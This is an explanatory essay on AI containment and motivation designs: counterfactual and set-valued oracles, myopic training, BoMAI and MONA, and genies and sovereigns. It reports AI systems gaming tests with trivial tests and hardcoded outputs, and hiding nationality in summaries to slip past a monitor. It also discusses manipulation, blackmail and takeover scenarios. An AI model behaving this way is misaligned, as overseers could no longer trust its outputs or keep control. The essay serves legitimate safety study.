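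Erasure also slows learning, because the oracle learns only from erased cases. If E happens 1% of the time, 1,000 lessons take about 100,000 questions. One participant in the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* worried that the constant zeros in between might teach the system the wrong thing. Another replied that the builders could skip the learning step in those cases, which seems to deal with the zeros but not the slowness.

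A machine must also be able to score the answers. The oracle gives a useful answer to "Will this treatment work?" only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer is erased. Requiring machine scoring excludes much of what the 2012 paper meant by informative accuracy, because judging whether an explanation is informative requires a reader, and the counterfactual oracle can have no reader when its answer is scored.

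### How hidden answers leak

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid operators to ask a question again after its answer has been erased, even though operators will want to if the question is important. If the first oracle expects people to put the same question to a second one, it will forecast a world in which they have read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect real operators to break the rule, perhaps by rephrasing the question or splitting it into parts. Each time they did, they would train the oracle on a world that its answers had influenced.

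They also show that two careful users can cause the problem together. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but expects people to read the other's.

In the concert example, if one oracle's forecast is erased, the public relies on the other's, so each oracle should forecast 60 plus half of the other's forecast. Both forecasts can follow this rule only if each is 120, which is the self-fulfilling answer again, even though both oracles work as designed. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding this answer would require an oracle that predicts a world where oracles cannot exist. They know of no way to train one, because there are no real outcomes from such a world to compare its predictions with.

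The automated judge could also fail. A sceptic in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* argued that using one only moves the problem, since the judge must now withstand a superintelligence, and people can't check the answers for an attack without breaking the rule against reading them. A defender answered that the judge can be very simple. That is persuasive when the judge only has to subtract one number from another, but less so when the answers are long texts. The judge might have to compare those with a real text using another machine-learning model, which the oracle could learn to fool.

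Long answers can be dangerous even when the oracle is honest. In a 2019 post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered prizes for good questions to put to oracles. One entrant suggested that users promise to spend a week, if the oracle stayed silent, working out the most useful message they could send to their past selves. The oracle would then predict that message. The entrant also pointed out that if a hostile AI appeared during that week and wrote the message itself, an accurate oracle would reproduce it. The risk grows if users relay messages from further in the future. The discussion produced a partial remedy, which was to stop using such oracles for a while after each erasure.

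These failures have a common source. The counterfactual oracle wants a high score for accuracy, just like the oracle that announces 120 or a certain bank run. The builders have changed only when its output channel is open, so that it is scored only when its answer is hidden from human readers. Hiding the answer limits the channel in order to make an otherwise risky motive harmless. Bostrom meant his two barriers, a box and a safe goal, to hold separately, but here the safe goal depends on the box. If the hidden answers leak, the desire to be accurate again gives the oracle a reason to manipulate its readers.

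### Choosing from a fixed list

The low-bandwidth oracle lets people read every answer and relies on a list of permitted answers for safety. If the list for the concert is 50, 100 and 150, the errors would be 35, 10 and 15, so the oracle answers 100. It would have chosen 120 if the list had included it. For the bank, the restriction fails completely if the list is "10%" and "90%", because either answer would come true if given, and the oracle is free to choose between them.

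The advantage of this design is that people can judge the result. Suppose a funder has a million possible research projects and wants to know which will do best. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the funder pay for the project the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. The funder can judge this entirely subjectively, because it only needs to recognise good work on seeing it. However, the oracle may favour projects that please the funder without being good, which is a mild form of the manipulation the design is meant to prevent.

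*Contest* adapts the question to the counterfactual oracle. The funder promises to fund two randomly chosen projects whenever the answer is erased, and to compare them after a year. The oracle then says which project it expects would win most consistently. The funder's reaction to the answer therefore doesn't affect the score, but the funder must occasionally spend a year's money on two random projects.

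Roughly, the counterfactual oracle suits questions with long or detailed answers that a simple program can check and that people's reactions won't affect much. The low-bandwidth oracle suits questions with a short list of harmless answers, where a person has to judge the result and giving an answer can't make it true. Neither works well for the bank example. Both designs also require the oracle to care only about its reward for the current question.

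### Competing oracles and answers that are ranges

Other researchers have tried to let people read an oracle's answers without giving the oracle anything to gain from their reaction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a decision maker who asks two or more predictors what would follow from each available action, then takes the action that looks best. The predictors compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game, where one predictor's gain is another's loss. Steering the decision maker towards a more predictable action would help all the predictors equally, so none would gain an advantage over the others. The paper proves that only zero-sum competition achieves this. In a toy environment, training with this competition stopped a model from influencing outcomes faster than simply removing the incentive did. The argument depends on the predictors being rivals, which might not hold for copies of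 one system with a common aim.

Another proposal allows an oracle's answers to influence people but removes its choice among possible answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult oracles to be influenced by the answers. He objects to counterfactual questions because their premise is false as soon as somebody reads the reply, so the answer describes the wrong world. He worries instead about the oracle's freedom to choose among several self-consistent answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced. An oracle that picks one of them is deciding her future on grounds that her question didn't supply.

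Heitzig's oracle reports a set of values instead. Let f(C) be the probability that results when the oracle announces the set C. He requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any subset of the announced set that a reader might adopt, including the empty set, which stands for no answer. Whichever subset the reader adopts, the result lies within the announced set, and everything in the announced set would result from adopting some subset. Many sets may meet these conditions, but Knaster and Tarski's theorem about ordered collections guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others. The oracle must report that smallest set, so it has nothing left to choose.

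In the concert example, 100 people come if the oracle gives no answer, so the set must include 100. A reader might take 100 as the forecast, and then 110 people would come, so the set must also include 110. The same reasoning adds 115, and so on towards 120. If the oracle has to answer with an unbroken range, it answers "100 to 120".

One end of the concert range is the counterfactual oracle's answer, and the other is the answer of an oracle scored in the ordinary way. Organisers who put out 120 chairs would have enough. This range is an instance of Heitzig's main result for simple questions, where the range runs from what would happen with no information to the self-fulfilling value that a reader would eventually reach by starting there and asking repeatedly. The proof assumes that the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast, that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and that announcing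 a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than some single number within it. On the newspaper's curve, a bank with a 40% chance of a run without a forecast gets the range 10–40%, and a bank at 70% gets 70–90%.

In one version of the start-up example, however, the founder finds wide ranges unsettling, which breaks the last assumption, and her chance of success with no forecast is 40%. The smallest set is then a band from 10% to about 26% with a scatter of separate points above it. It leaves out 80% and 90%, although both would come true if announced. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, but in this case its answer is "10% to 90%", which gives the founder very little information. He leaves open which rule is better, so the designers, rather than the oracle, still have to choose between them in advance.

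He offers the method partly as an addition to the work of LawZero, a nonprofit that uses counterfactual questions to train predictors that have no goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a separate component chooses among self-consistent predictions by explicit criteria that people can audit, and the smallest set could be one such criterion.

Heitzig's evidence consists of theorems and worked examples, and applying these to a trained oracle would be a large step. To compute the set, the system has to know how people would react to every answer it might give, but it can observe their reactions only to the answer it actually gives. It has to estimate the other reactions, and Heitzig lists how to do so among the open questions. A manipulative oracle would also need an accurate model of how people respond to each possible answer, so the proposal is safe only if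 the system uses that model to find the prescribed set and for nothing else.

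## Short time horizons, and why they may need a box

The counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles both need a system that cares only about its reward for the current question. This is a form of myopia, which means caring only about results within a short period, such as one question or one episode. Builders could make any of the four types myopic. A genie could care only about its current command, and a sovereign that trades shares could care only about the day's profit. Builders could train a tool by counting only the errors in its current calculation.

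Short time horizons are appealing because most of the behaviour Bostrom worries about takes a long time to benefit a system. A system whose goals cover only the next few minutes gains little from gathering resources or copying itself onto other computers.

### Discount rates and resets

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered giving an oracle a very high discount rate. A system that discounts the future multiplies the value of a reward by some factor γ, below 1, for every minute it has to wait, so a reward R that is t minutes away is worth γᵗR now. If γ is 0.5, a reward an hour away is worth 0.5⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸, of the same reward now. An oracle with that discount rate would almost never start a plan whose reward was an hour away.

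Discounting may not deter quick plans. Suppose the oracle earns 1 point for an honest answer now, but could break into its own scoring system within five minutes and award itself 1,000 points. Discounting divides that reward by 32, which still leaves it worth about 31 points. The builders could cap the score, or they could use a box to make sure that no harmful plan works within five minutes.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested the other way to shorten an oracle's plans, which is to reset it after every answer. A reset is capability control because it erases the oracle's memory without changing its goals, which may still favor a plan that spans many questions. The oracle restarts with the same goals and knowledge each time, so it could work out the same plan again or try to fit the whole plan into one answer.

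Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that a chain of short-term goals can serve a long-term one. A walker who only looks for slightly higher ground may reach the top of a hill without having planned to. Similarly, an oracle that wants its operators to be pleased with it in the next minute might make them a little more trusting each time, until they gave it powers it had never set out to get.

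### A sealed room with one door

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combined a short horizon with a box and proved a theorem about the combination. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring it a high reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A very capable learner might find that the surest way to get a high reward is to take control of whatever supplies it, and of anyone who might interfere.

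Each episode begins when a human operator enters a sealed room that contains the computer, and the door locks. BoMAI prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1, and the exchange repeats for a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to leave early, but before the door opens, the computer completes the episode with a reward of 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the total reward for the current episode and gives no weight to later episodes.

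BoMAI's words can affect the world outside the room only after the operator has given every reward BoMAI is designed to maximize. Even if BoMAI could work out exactly how to seize power, doing so would not increase its reward.

An invented example shows why the design needs both the room and the short horizon. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the system can earn 0.6 at each step by working honestly, or act outside the room to take over the source of its rewards. The takeover would take three steps without reward, and every later step would earn 1.

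| Design | Reward for honest work | Reward for a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no box | 6 | 7 |
| Box, counting 100 episodes | 600 | 990 |
| Box and short horizon | 6 | 0 |

With a short horizon but no box, the system can act over a network during the episode and still receive full reward for seven steps. With a box but a long horizon, it can spend the whole first episode persuading the operator to leave and rig the rewards, then collect 10 points in each of the other 99 episodes. With both a box and a short horizon, sending the operator out early brings only zeros, and anything the operator does later comes too late to affect the reward for that episode.

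### What the theorem needs

That argument describes BoMAI's real situation, but BoMAI acts on a model of the world that it has to learn from experience. Cohen and colleagues point out a mistaken belief that would defeat the design. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is the stored figure rather than the one the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting some process outside the box that would later alter the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the evidence equally well, so further experience won't show BoMAI which one is correct.

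To address this, BoMAI favours models that use little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells for these predictions starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with 10²⁰ times less weight. Between episodes, a model can use any amount of memory to work out what has happened outside without lowering its starting weight.

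The sealed room makes this penalty useful. Nothing that happens outside can affect the room until the door opens, so a model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode without losing accuracy. A model in which outside events later change the reward must also track those events, which should take more memory.

In this theorem, a model is benign if the rewards it models for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. A separate theorem concerns ability. A human mentor sometimes takes over BoMAI's side of the conversation for a whole episode, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and needs the mentor less and less.

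The safety proof assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that the true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. The proof depends most on this last assumption, and the evidence for it is slight. On a public leaderboard for reinforcement-learning programs, the better-performing programs used more memory in larger environments. To consider the true model, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternative worlds, so nobody could build it as it stands.

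The theorem also describes only long-run behavior and leaves open when the safe period begins. A harsher penalty on memory gives the true model less weight at the start, so presumably BoMAI would take longer to learn. Cohen and colleagues expect it to become safe early, because it can easily learn that reward stops once the door opens, and would probably do so well before it knew enough about the outside world to plan there. That seems plausible, but they admit that this part of the argument is informal.

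A lack of ambition also doesn't make BoMAI harmless. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, and the reward doesn't depend on what the operator does with the answer afterwards. Cohen and colleagues regard deception as a fault that people could correct by trial and error. For instance, if a proposal turned out to be faulty, the operators could ask in a later episode for the best argument against the next proposal. This would work for research proposals, but it would not protect people living below a dam that BoMAI had wrongly declared safe.

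They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. For this to work, the operator would have to remember it while a very persuasive AI argued otherwise.

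### Short-sighted learners that act for the future

BoMAI is short-sighted by definition, because the formula for choosing its actions contains only the rewards of the current episode. A trained system, however, may not behave as its training formula suggests. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem in some very simple learners. They focused on algorithms that change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that makes its readers easier to predict. A recommender that considers only the next click should not try to gain in this way, and they studied what might make it act as if it were trying to.

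In one of their tests, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but cooperating raises the next reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A truly myopic learner should still defect. Ordinary learners with a discount factor of 0, which gives later rewards no weight, nearly always did.

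The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, especially when populations were large and replacements were frequent. A learner that cooperates regularly usually benefits from its own previous move, so it scores well and the outer loop copies it, even if no individual learner looks ahead.

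One method, Q-learning, failed the test even without an outer loop. It keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and in three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Such a learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when the reward is 0, and most of its experience of defecting comes just after it has defected, when the reward is −0.5. This difference can cancel out the half-point that defecting always gains.

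As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the game after every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. Cooperation then fell close to its normal low level in most cases, but still reached 20% with ten learners and a replacement round after every step. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner but also made readers' interests change faster and further.

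These learners were tiny, and the basic one in the game had only one adjustable number. But the effect of the outer loop doesn't obviously depend on the learner's size. A company adds an outer loop by hand when it trains several chatbots on single replies and then releases the one that kept customers longest.

### Approval in place of foresight

The best evidence from language models comes from *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025). They tried to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Their method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA).

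Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the reward for that step plus the rewards that follow:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

Here *i* is the current step and *T* the last one, and the later rewards may be discounted. MONA trains the action on two quantities that both belong to the current step:

r(immediate) + r(approval)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards after the current step have no influence, whereas a discount rate would only shrink them.

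In *MONA*, a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of foresight. In ordinary training, foresight comes from optimisation, which favours whatever plan turns out to bring a high reward, whether or not anybody understands it. In MONA, it comes from the reward itself, which reflects an overseer's judgement of how useful an action looks. The system can still take part in long projects, but training gives it no incentive to pursue long plans that make no sense to the overseer.

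The researchers also proved that an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control every later state of its environment and every later reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent may therefore still try to make a bad action look good to the overseer, but it gains nothing by setting up a later hack.

The researchers compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was writing trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list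 already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It earned a high reward but did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA version earned less reward in training but did better on those tests. The set-up was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

In another environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3).

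With ordinary training, the model made nearly perfect decisions and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, so that the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA version got about 70% of decisions right, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

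The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring caused it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training began.

The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The program can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for a double reward. It learned to do this with longer horizons but not with a horizon of one step.

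*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures from the original team's released data on a neural-network version. Ordinary training ended with hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Because these figures come from the original runs, they are not an independent replication. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a program that always hacked, and it unlearned the hack, so the method did more than keep the program from discovering it.

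They also report an experiment that showed no difference between ordinary training and MONA. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, such as hiding their limits in the size of their opening bids, but they always went back to competing, just as they did under MONA.

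This is good evidence that a short training horizon can prevent specific hacks in small, controlled tasks. But both language-model environments had only two steps, and none of the experiments had an outer loop like the one in Krueger's study. If developers trained several MONA agents and kept whichever produced the best results over a month, they would presumably bring back some of the long-term selection that MONA removes.

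### What short sight costs

A system that cares only about the current step will not, unaided, act for a later benefit. Without an approval signal, the program in Camera Dropbox needed a longer horizon even to complete the task honestly. Human approval supplies some of the missing foresight. If the overseer scores each action by how well an expert could carry on from there, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It may do better, because it picks the best available action at each step, even when the expert would have chosen another.

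An agent trained with MONA misses good plans that nobody can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it, because the overseer wouldn't have approved. In Go that is a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. In a task with a flawed reward, an incomprehensible plan might be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer can't tell which. The team meant MONA for systems with strongly superhuman abilities and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still find and correct.

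The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. This rule partly replaces BoMAI's sealed room, because it stops the action's later effects from influencing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues broke the rule in the loan task by giving the model's summaries to a frozen copy of a language model, letting it make the decisions, and using the results as approval. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again, even though the training was still myopic.

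Outcomes can also influence the overseer's approval indirectly. An overseer might ask a prediction market how useful an action will be, and the traders might notice the hidden code in a loan summary. They would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without knowing it was there. The safest overseers approve only what they could have finished themselves, but they also restrict the agent most.

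People can't judge every step of a system that takes millions of steps, so a practical version would probably need a trained model to predict their approval. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. His best run with a learned overseer showed no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. A program that still fails most of the time has had little chance to learn a hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

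A commenter under the DeepMind blog post asked whether agents would simply learn to produce actions that looked good to their judges but achieved nothing. Another participant replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu by mistake, but would then approve going back and would be unlikely to repeat the mistake. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. This is reassuring for agents of modest ability. For more capable agents, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that they could still exploit the approval, though it expects myopic training to leave much less room for hacks.

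Short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted goals either. A system may acquire goals that differ from its reward, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent could use a single step to commit its later selves to a plan of its own. Training would give it no incentive to do this but might not prevent it. The old warning about chains of short-term goals also applies, since each step towards a bad outcome might look to the overseer like the best one available at the time.

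MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose steps small enough to judge accurately and far too small to do unacceptable damage. The damage one step can do depends on what the system can access as well as on its horizon. If one command can empty a bank account, a one-command horizon does not protect the money, so somebody has to restrict the system's access to the account.

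## Genies and sovereigns

A system that can empty a bank account on request is a genie rather than an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treated genies and sovereigns as obviously dangerous and oracles as more benign, at least on the surface. Bostrom examines all three more closely in his book and is less sure of this ranking.

### From command to waiting

A genie receives a command, interprets it, makes a plan, carries out the plan and waits for the next command. Different safeguards protect the user at different steps.

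Before a genie acts, its builders can restrict who may give it commands. Bostrom mentions a genie that obeys only a designated authority. This is capability control, since the restriction works regardless of the system's goals. But the authority could become corrupt, or somebody could blackmail it.

A superintelligent genie would probably understand what its user meant better than most people would. It would act on that understanding only if its goal were to carry out the user's intention rather than the literal words of the command, and confining the genie would not change its goal.

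Limits on action and limits on motivation can both shape a genie's plan. *Task-directed AGI* (artificial general intelligence), an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, recommends commands of limited scope, which a genie can complete with a bounded amount of effort. Limiting scope in this way is a form of domesticity. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates the danger of unbounded effort with Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. The broomstick keeps adding water until it has flooded the workshop.

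A clear finishing point doesn't solve this, as with the machine whose goal was exactly one million paperclips. Letting the genie accept any plan that is good enough, say one with a 99% chance of success, doesn't solve it either. Carrying water from the well might have a 99.5% chance of filling the cauldron, while building a second machine to keep it full by any means might have a 99.99% chance. Both plans pass, and the rule gives the genie no reason to prefer the harmless one. Yudkowsky (2016) raises this objection in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* and lists "mild optimization" as an open problem. A mild optimiser would do the job adequately and stop, without creating anything that tries harder.

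Capability control can also limit the plan, if the builders leave out abilities that the task doesn't need. A genie that fills cauldrons, for example, doesn't need virology. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, describes the aim as not running a dangerous search, rather than running it and making sure that it returns the right answer. But particular abilities often follow from general ones, so a machine that is very good at science may work out virology for itself.

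During execution, the builders can limit the genie's materials and equipment, or have it make a large change in stages, with a review after each stage. The final step is waiting, which can result from a limit on motivation or a limit on action. The genie may have the goal of waiting, or it may be unable to act until somebody lets it.

### One command, three genies

Yudkowsky's test case is a command to paint all the cars on Earth pink.

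A genie that literally follows a command to paint cars pink might paint everything in sight to avoid missing anything that could count as a car. It might use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper, choose a poisonous paint, or run over people who stand in the way. It might also build machines that go on copying themselves after the last car is finished. Bostrom warns that a literal-minded genie with enough power might kill its user and everyone else the first time anybody used it. It might do this to prevent people from repainting their cars.

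The user could try to forbid each of these outcomes in advance, but would have to think of them all. Alternatively, the genie could be designed to avoid large side effects in general, on the theory that a big effect is easier to define than a bad one. This approach also has loopholes, since a genie designed to change as little as possible might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the pink cars.

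A genie that follows the intention would use ordinary car paint, leave the windscreens clear and stop when it had finished. Bostrom calls this ideal a super-butler. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes levels between the literal genie and the butler, using the command "cure cancer" as an example. At the lowest level, the genie doesn't know that the patient's survival matters, so the user has to veto plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient. One level up, it knows that people care about health, so without being told to, it proposes sealing any blood vessels it cuts. At a higher level, it tracks what the user expects to happen and reports where its own forecast differs. The next levels add a psychological model of the user, and then a model of what the user would want after learning more.

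Each level saves the user some checking, but the genie needs a better model of human minds, which would also help it deceive people if its goals were wrong. Arbital therefore lists another design, the behaviorist genie, which knows a great deal about materials and very little about minds. This is a kind of stunting that gives up some of the butler's understanding to make manipulation harder.

The third version, which Bostrom calls a genie-with-a-preview, describes the likely outcome and asks for approval before it starts. It might report that the job will close most roads for a week and make ambulances harder to recognise. The user could then exempt ambulances or cancel the job. The veto is capability control if the genie cannot act without approval, but whether the description is honest depends on the genie's goals.

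In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace doubts that a preview would catch the mistakes that matter most. In a short conversation, the genie can describe very little of the future. A genie that roughly understands its user's values will already have avoided the blatant disasters, so the remaining faults will be subtle, and the user will notice them only if the genie points them out. To point one out, the genie has to know that it might bother the user without being sure that it would. The ambulances are an example. But suppose the new paint slowly destroys a lichen that grows on old cars, and the genie doesn't know that anybody cares about lichen. It won't mention the lichen, so the user will approve the plan. A preview therefore helps when the genie is uncertain about the user's values, but does little when it is confidently wrong about them.

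A partial answer may come from the level of Arbital's hierarchy at which the genie tracks what the user expects. The genie could report that the lichen would die because the user doesn't expect it to, without knowing whether the user would mind. It would then need a model of the user's beliefs but not of their values. However, a plan to repaint every car on Earth would have thousands of effects that the user didn't expect, and the genie would again need some idea of which ones mattered in order to pick out ten of them.

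Approval also wears out. Arbital describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the genie is almost always right and the user stops checking carefully. A genie that carries out 100 commands a day and gets 99% of them right makes one mistake a day. At 99.999999%, it would make one in about 2,700 years. A user could easily stop paying attention at the first level of reliability, when only the second would justify it. (Previews also cost time, which matters if less cautious rivals do without them.)

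### Blueprints instead of actions

Boxing protects people from an oracle by denying it the means to act, which is impossible with a genie because it must act to carry out commands. Bostrom considers a compromise in which the genie can build things only inside a fixed volume, enclosed by a hardened wall or by a barrier with explosives that go off if anything breaches it. He has little confidence that either would contain a superintelligence with versatile tools and a supply of materials.

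Bostrom then argues that even a perfectly confined genie would offer the user little that an oracle could not. If a genie in a sealed room could build a new kind of water pump, an oracle could print a blueprint for the same pump, which engineers could inspect before building anything. The genie would be quicker and more convenient, but he thinks this hardly makes up for losing the stronger boxing that suits an oracle.

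This is convincing as a comparison between those two machines, but it doesn't make the blueprint safe. Bostrom accepts that people who follow an oracle's plan could cause the same disaster as a genie that carried it out. They might spot the flaw first, but that depends on whether they can understand the plan and on which of its consequences the oracle discloses. A separate program that could explain those consequences in full generality would have to be another superintelligent oracle, which they would also have to trust.

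A blueprint also needs a wide output channel. A one-megabyte drawing contains about 8 million bits, far more than a few three-way answers can carry. The blueprint oracle still has no tools of its own, but it is no longer protected by short answers. In principle, people could get the drawing, or the code for a genie, even from a yes-or-no oracle by asking about one binary digit at a time. A one-megabyte file would take about 8 million questions, so they would at least have time to reconsider.

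The argument applies only to work that can be done inside a box. A boxed genie could not paint the world's cars, so the choice for that command is between an oracle that advises human painters and a genie that moves about freely. It is also harder to check genies by comparing several to see if they agree, as Bostrom suggests for oracles. Two honest genies might send different signals to their motors and do the job equally well, so a difference between their signals would not indicate a problem.

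### Safety that rests on goals

A sovereign is not limited to carrying out a command or to working in a particular place. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes it as a system intended neither to need nor to accept further direction, and as the hardest kind to build safely. Because it would not accept direction, a thief or a tyrant could not take it over, but its builders could not correct a mistake either.

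Boxing a sovereign would defeat its purpose. Domesticity mostly doesn't apply either, because a goal of limited scope contradicts an open-ended mandate. Bostrom suggests that two incentive methods might still apply. A sovereign might behave well because it operated among other systems of similar power, or because it suspected that it was in a simulation whose owners were judging it. The builders could hardly count on either, so safety depends almost entirely on the sovereign's goals.

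Those goals would have to cover every trade-off the system might ever face, and nobody knows how to write such a list. Indirect normativity suits this situation because the builders specify only a procedure for finding the right goals and leave the investigation to the machine. In one variant, the system acts on its best current guess about the answer before it has finished investigating, and revises the guess as it learns. The sovereign can then drop a mistaken view about what people want without changing its final goal, which is to do whatever the procedure recommends. If its builders had written the mistaken view directly into its final goal, the sovereign would have a reason to defend it.

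The method could also make it easier for people with different values to cooperate. Bostrom compares it to the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing a society's rules without knowing one's own place in it. If people can't predict what the method will recommend, they can't rig it in their own favour, and opposing groups may each agree to it because they expect it to prove them right.

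However, the builders still have to define the procedure, including whose wishes count and what it would mean for those people to have thought carefully. Bostrom hopes that a roughly correct definition would be enough, because a system with sound foundations would recognise and repair its remaining faults. That seems reasonable for faulty beliefs about the world, which further evidence would correct, but less so for a fault in the procedure, because the system would use that procedure to decide what counted as a fault.

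Builders could get some warning of what the sovereign would do by asking an oracle first. In Bostrom's description, the oracle might show pictures of the future, give average and lowest levels of well-being, and tell the life stories of a few randomly chosen inhabitants. If the future looked ruined, the builders would scrap the code. But a group that saw that it would lose out might withdraw its consent, and a reviewer who could adjust every detail might produce a future that merely suited their present tastes. Bostrom therefore suggests a simple veto, which the reviewer could use only a few times before the project ended.

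### Which safeguards fit which type

Bostrom closes his chapter with a comparison of the types. For oracles, genies and sovereigns, its main entries are these:

| | Oracle | Genie | Sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Fully applicable | Partly, if the genie works in a limited space | Not applicable |
| Domesticity | Fully applicable | Partly applicable | Mostly not applicable |
| Need to understand human intentions | Reduced | Greater than for an oracle | Great |
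| Chances for people to check | Verifying answers, comparing oracles | Previews, review after each stage | Possibly a preview and approval before launch |
| Power for whoever controls it | Great | Great | Potentially great for the sponsor |
| Protection against foolish use | Limited | Limited | Some, if the builders design it in |

The first two rows favour the oracle, then the genie, then the sovereign. The last two complicate this order because an oracle or a genie does what its operator asks, and the operator may be foolish or wicked. Builders could design a sovereign to give no person or group any special influence. Arbital adds that a sovereign tempts its makers mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power, while a genie tempts its users for as long as they have the genie.

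Bostrom also sees a risk in any goal that differs from what the sponsor ultimately wants. A genie that puts an unusually high value on obeying each command, or on causing few side effects, ranks some outcomes differently from its user. With enough care, the two rankings should agree on every outcome that is at all likely, but he thinks one could argue against introducing even a small mismatch.

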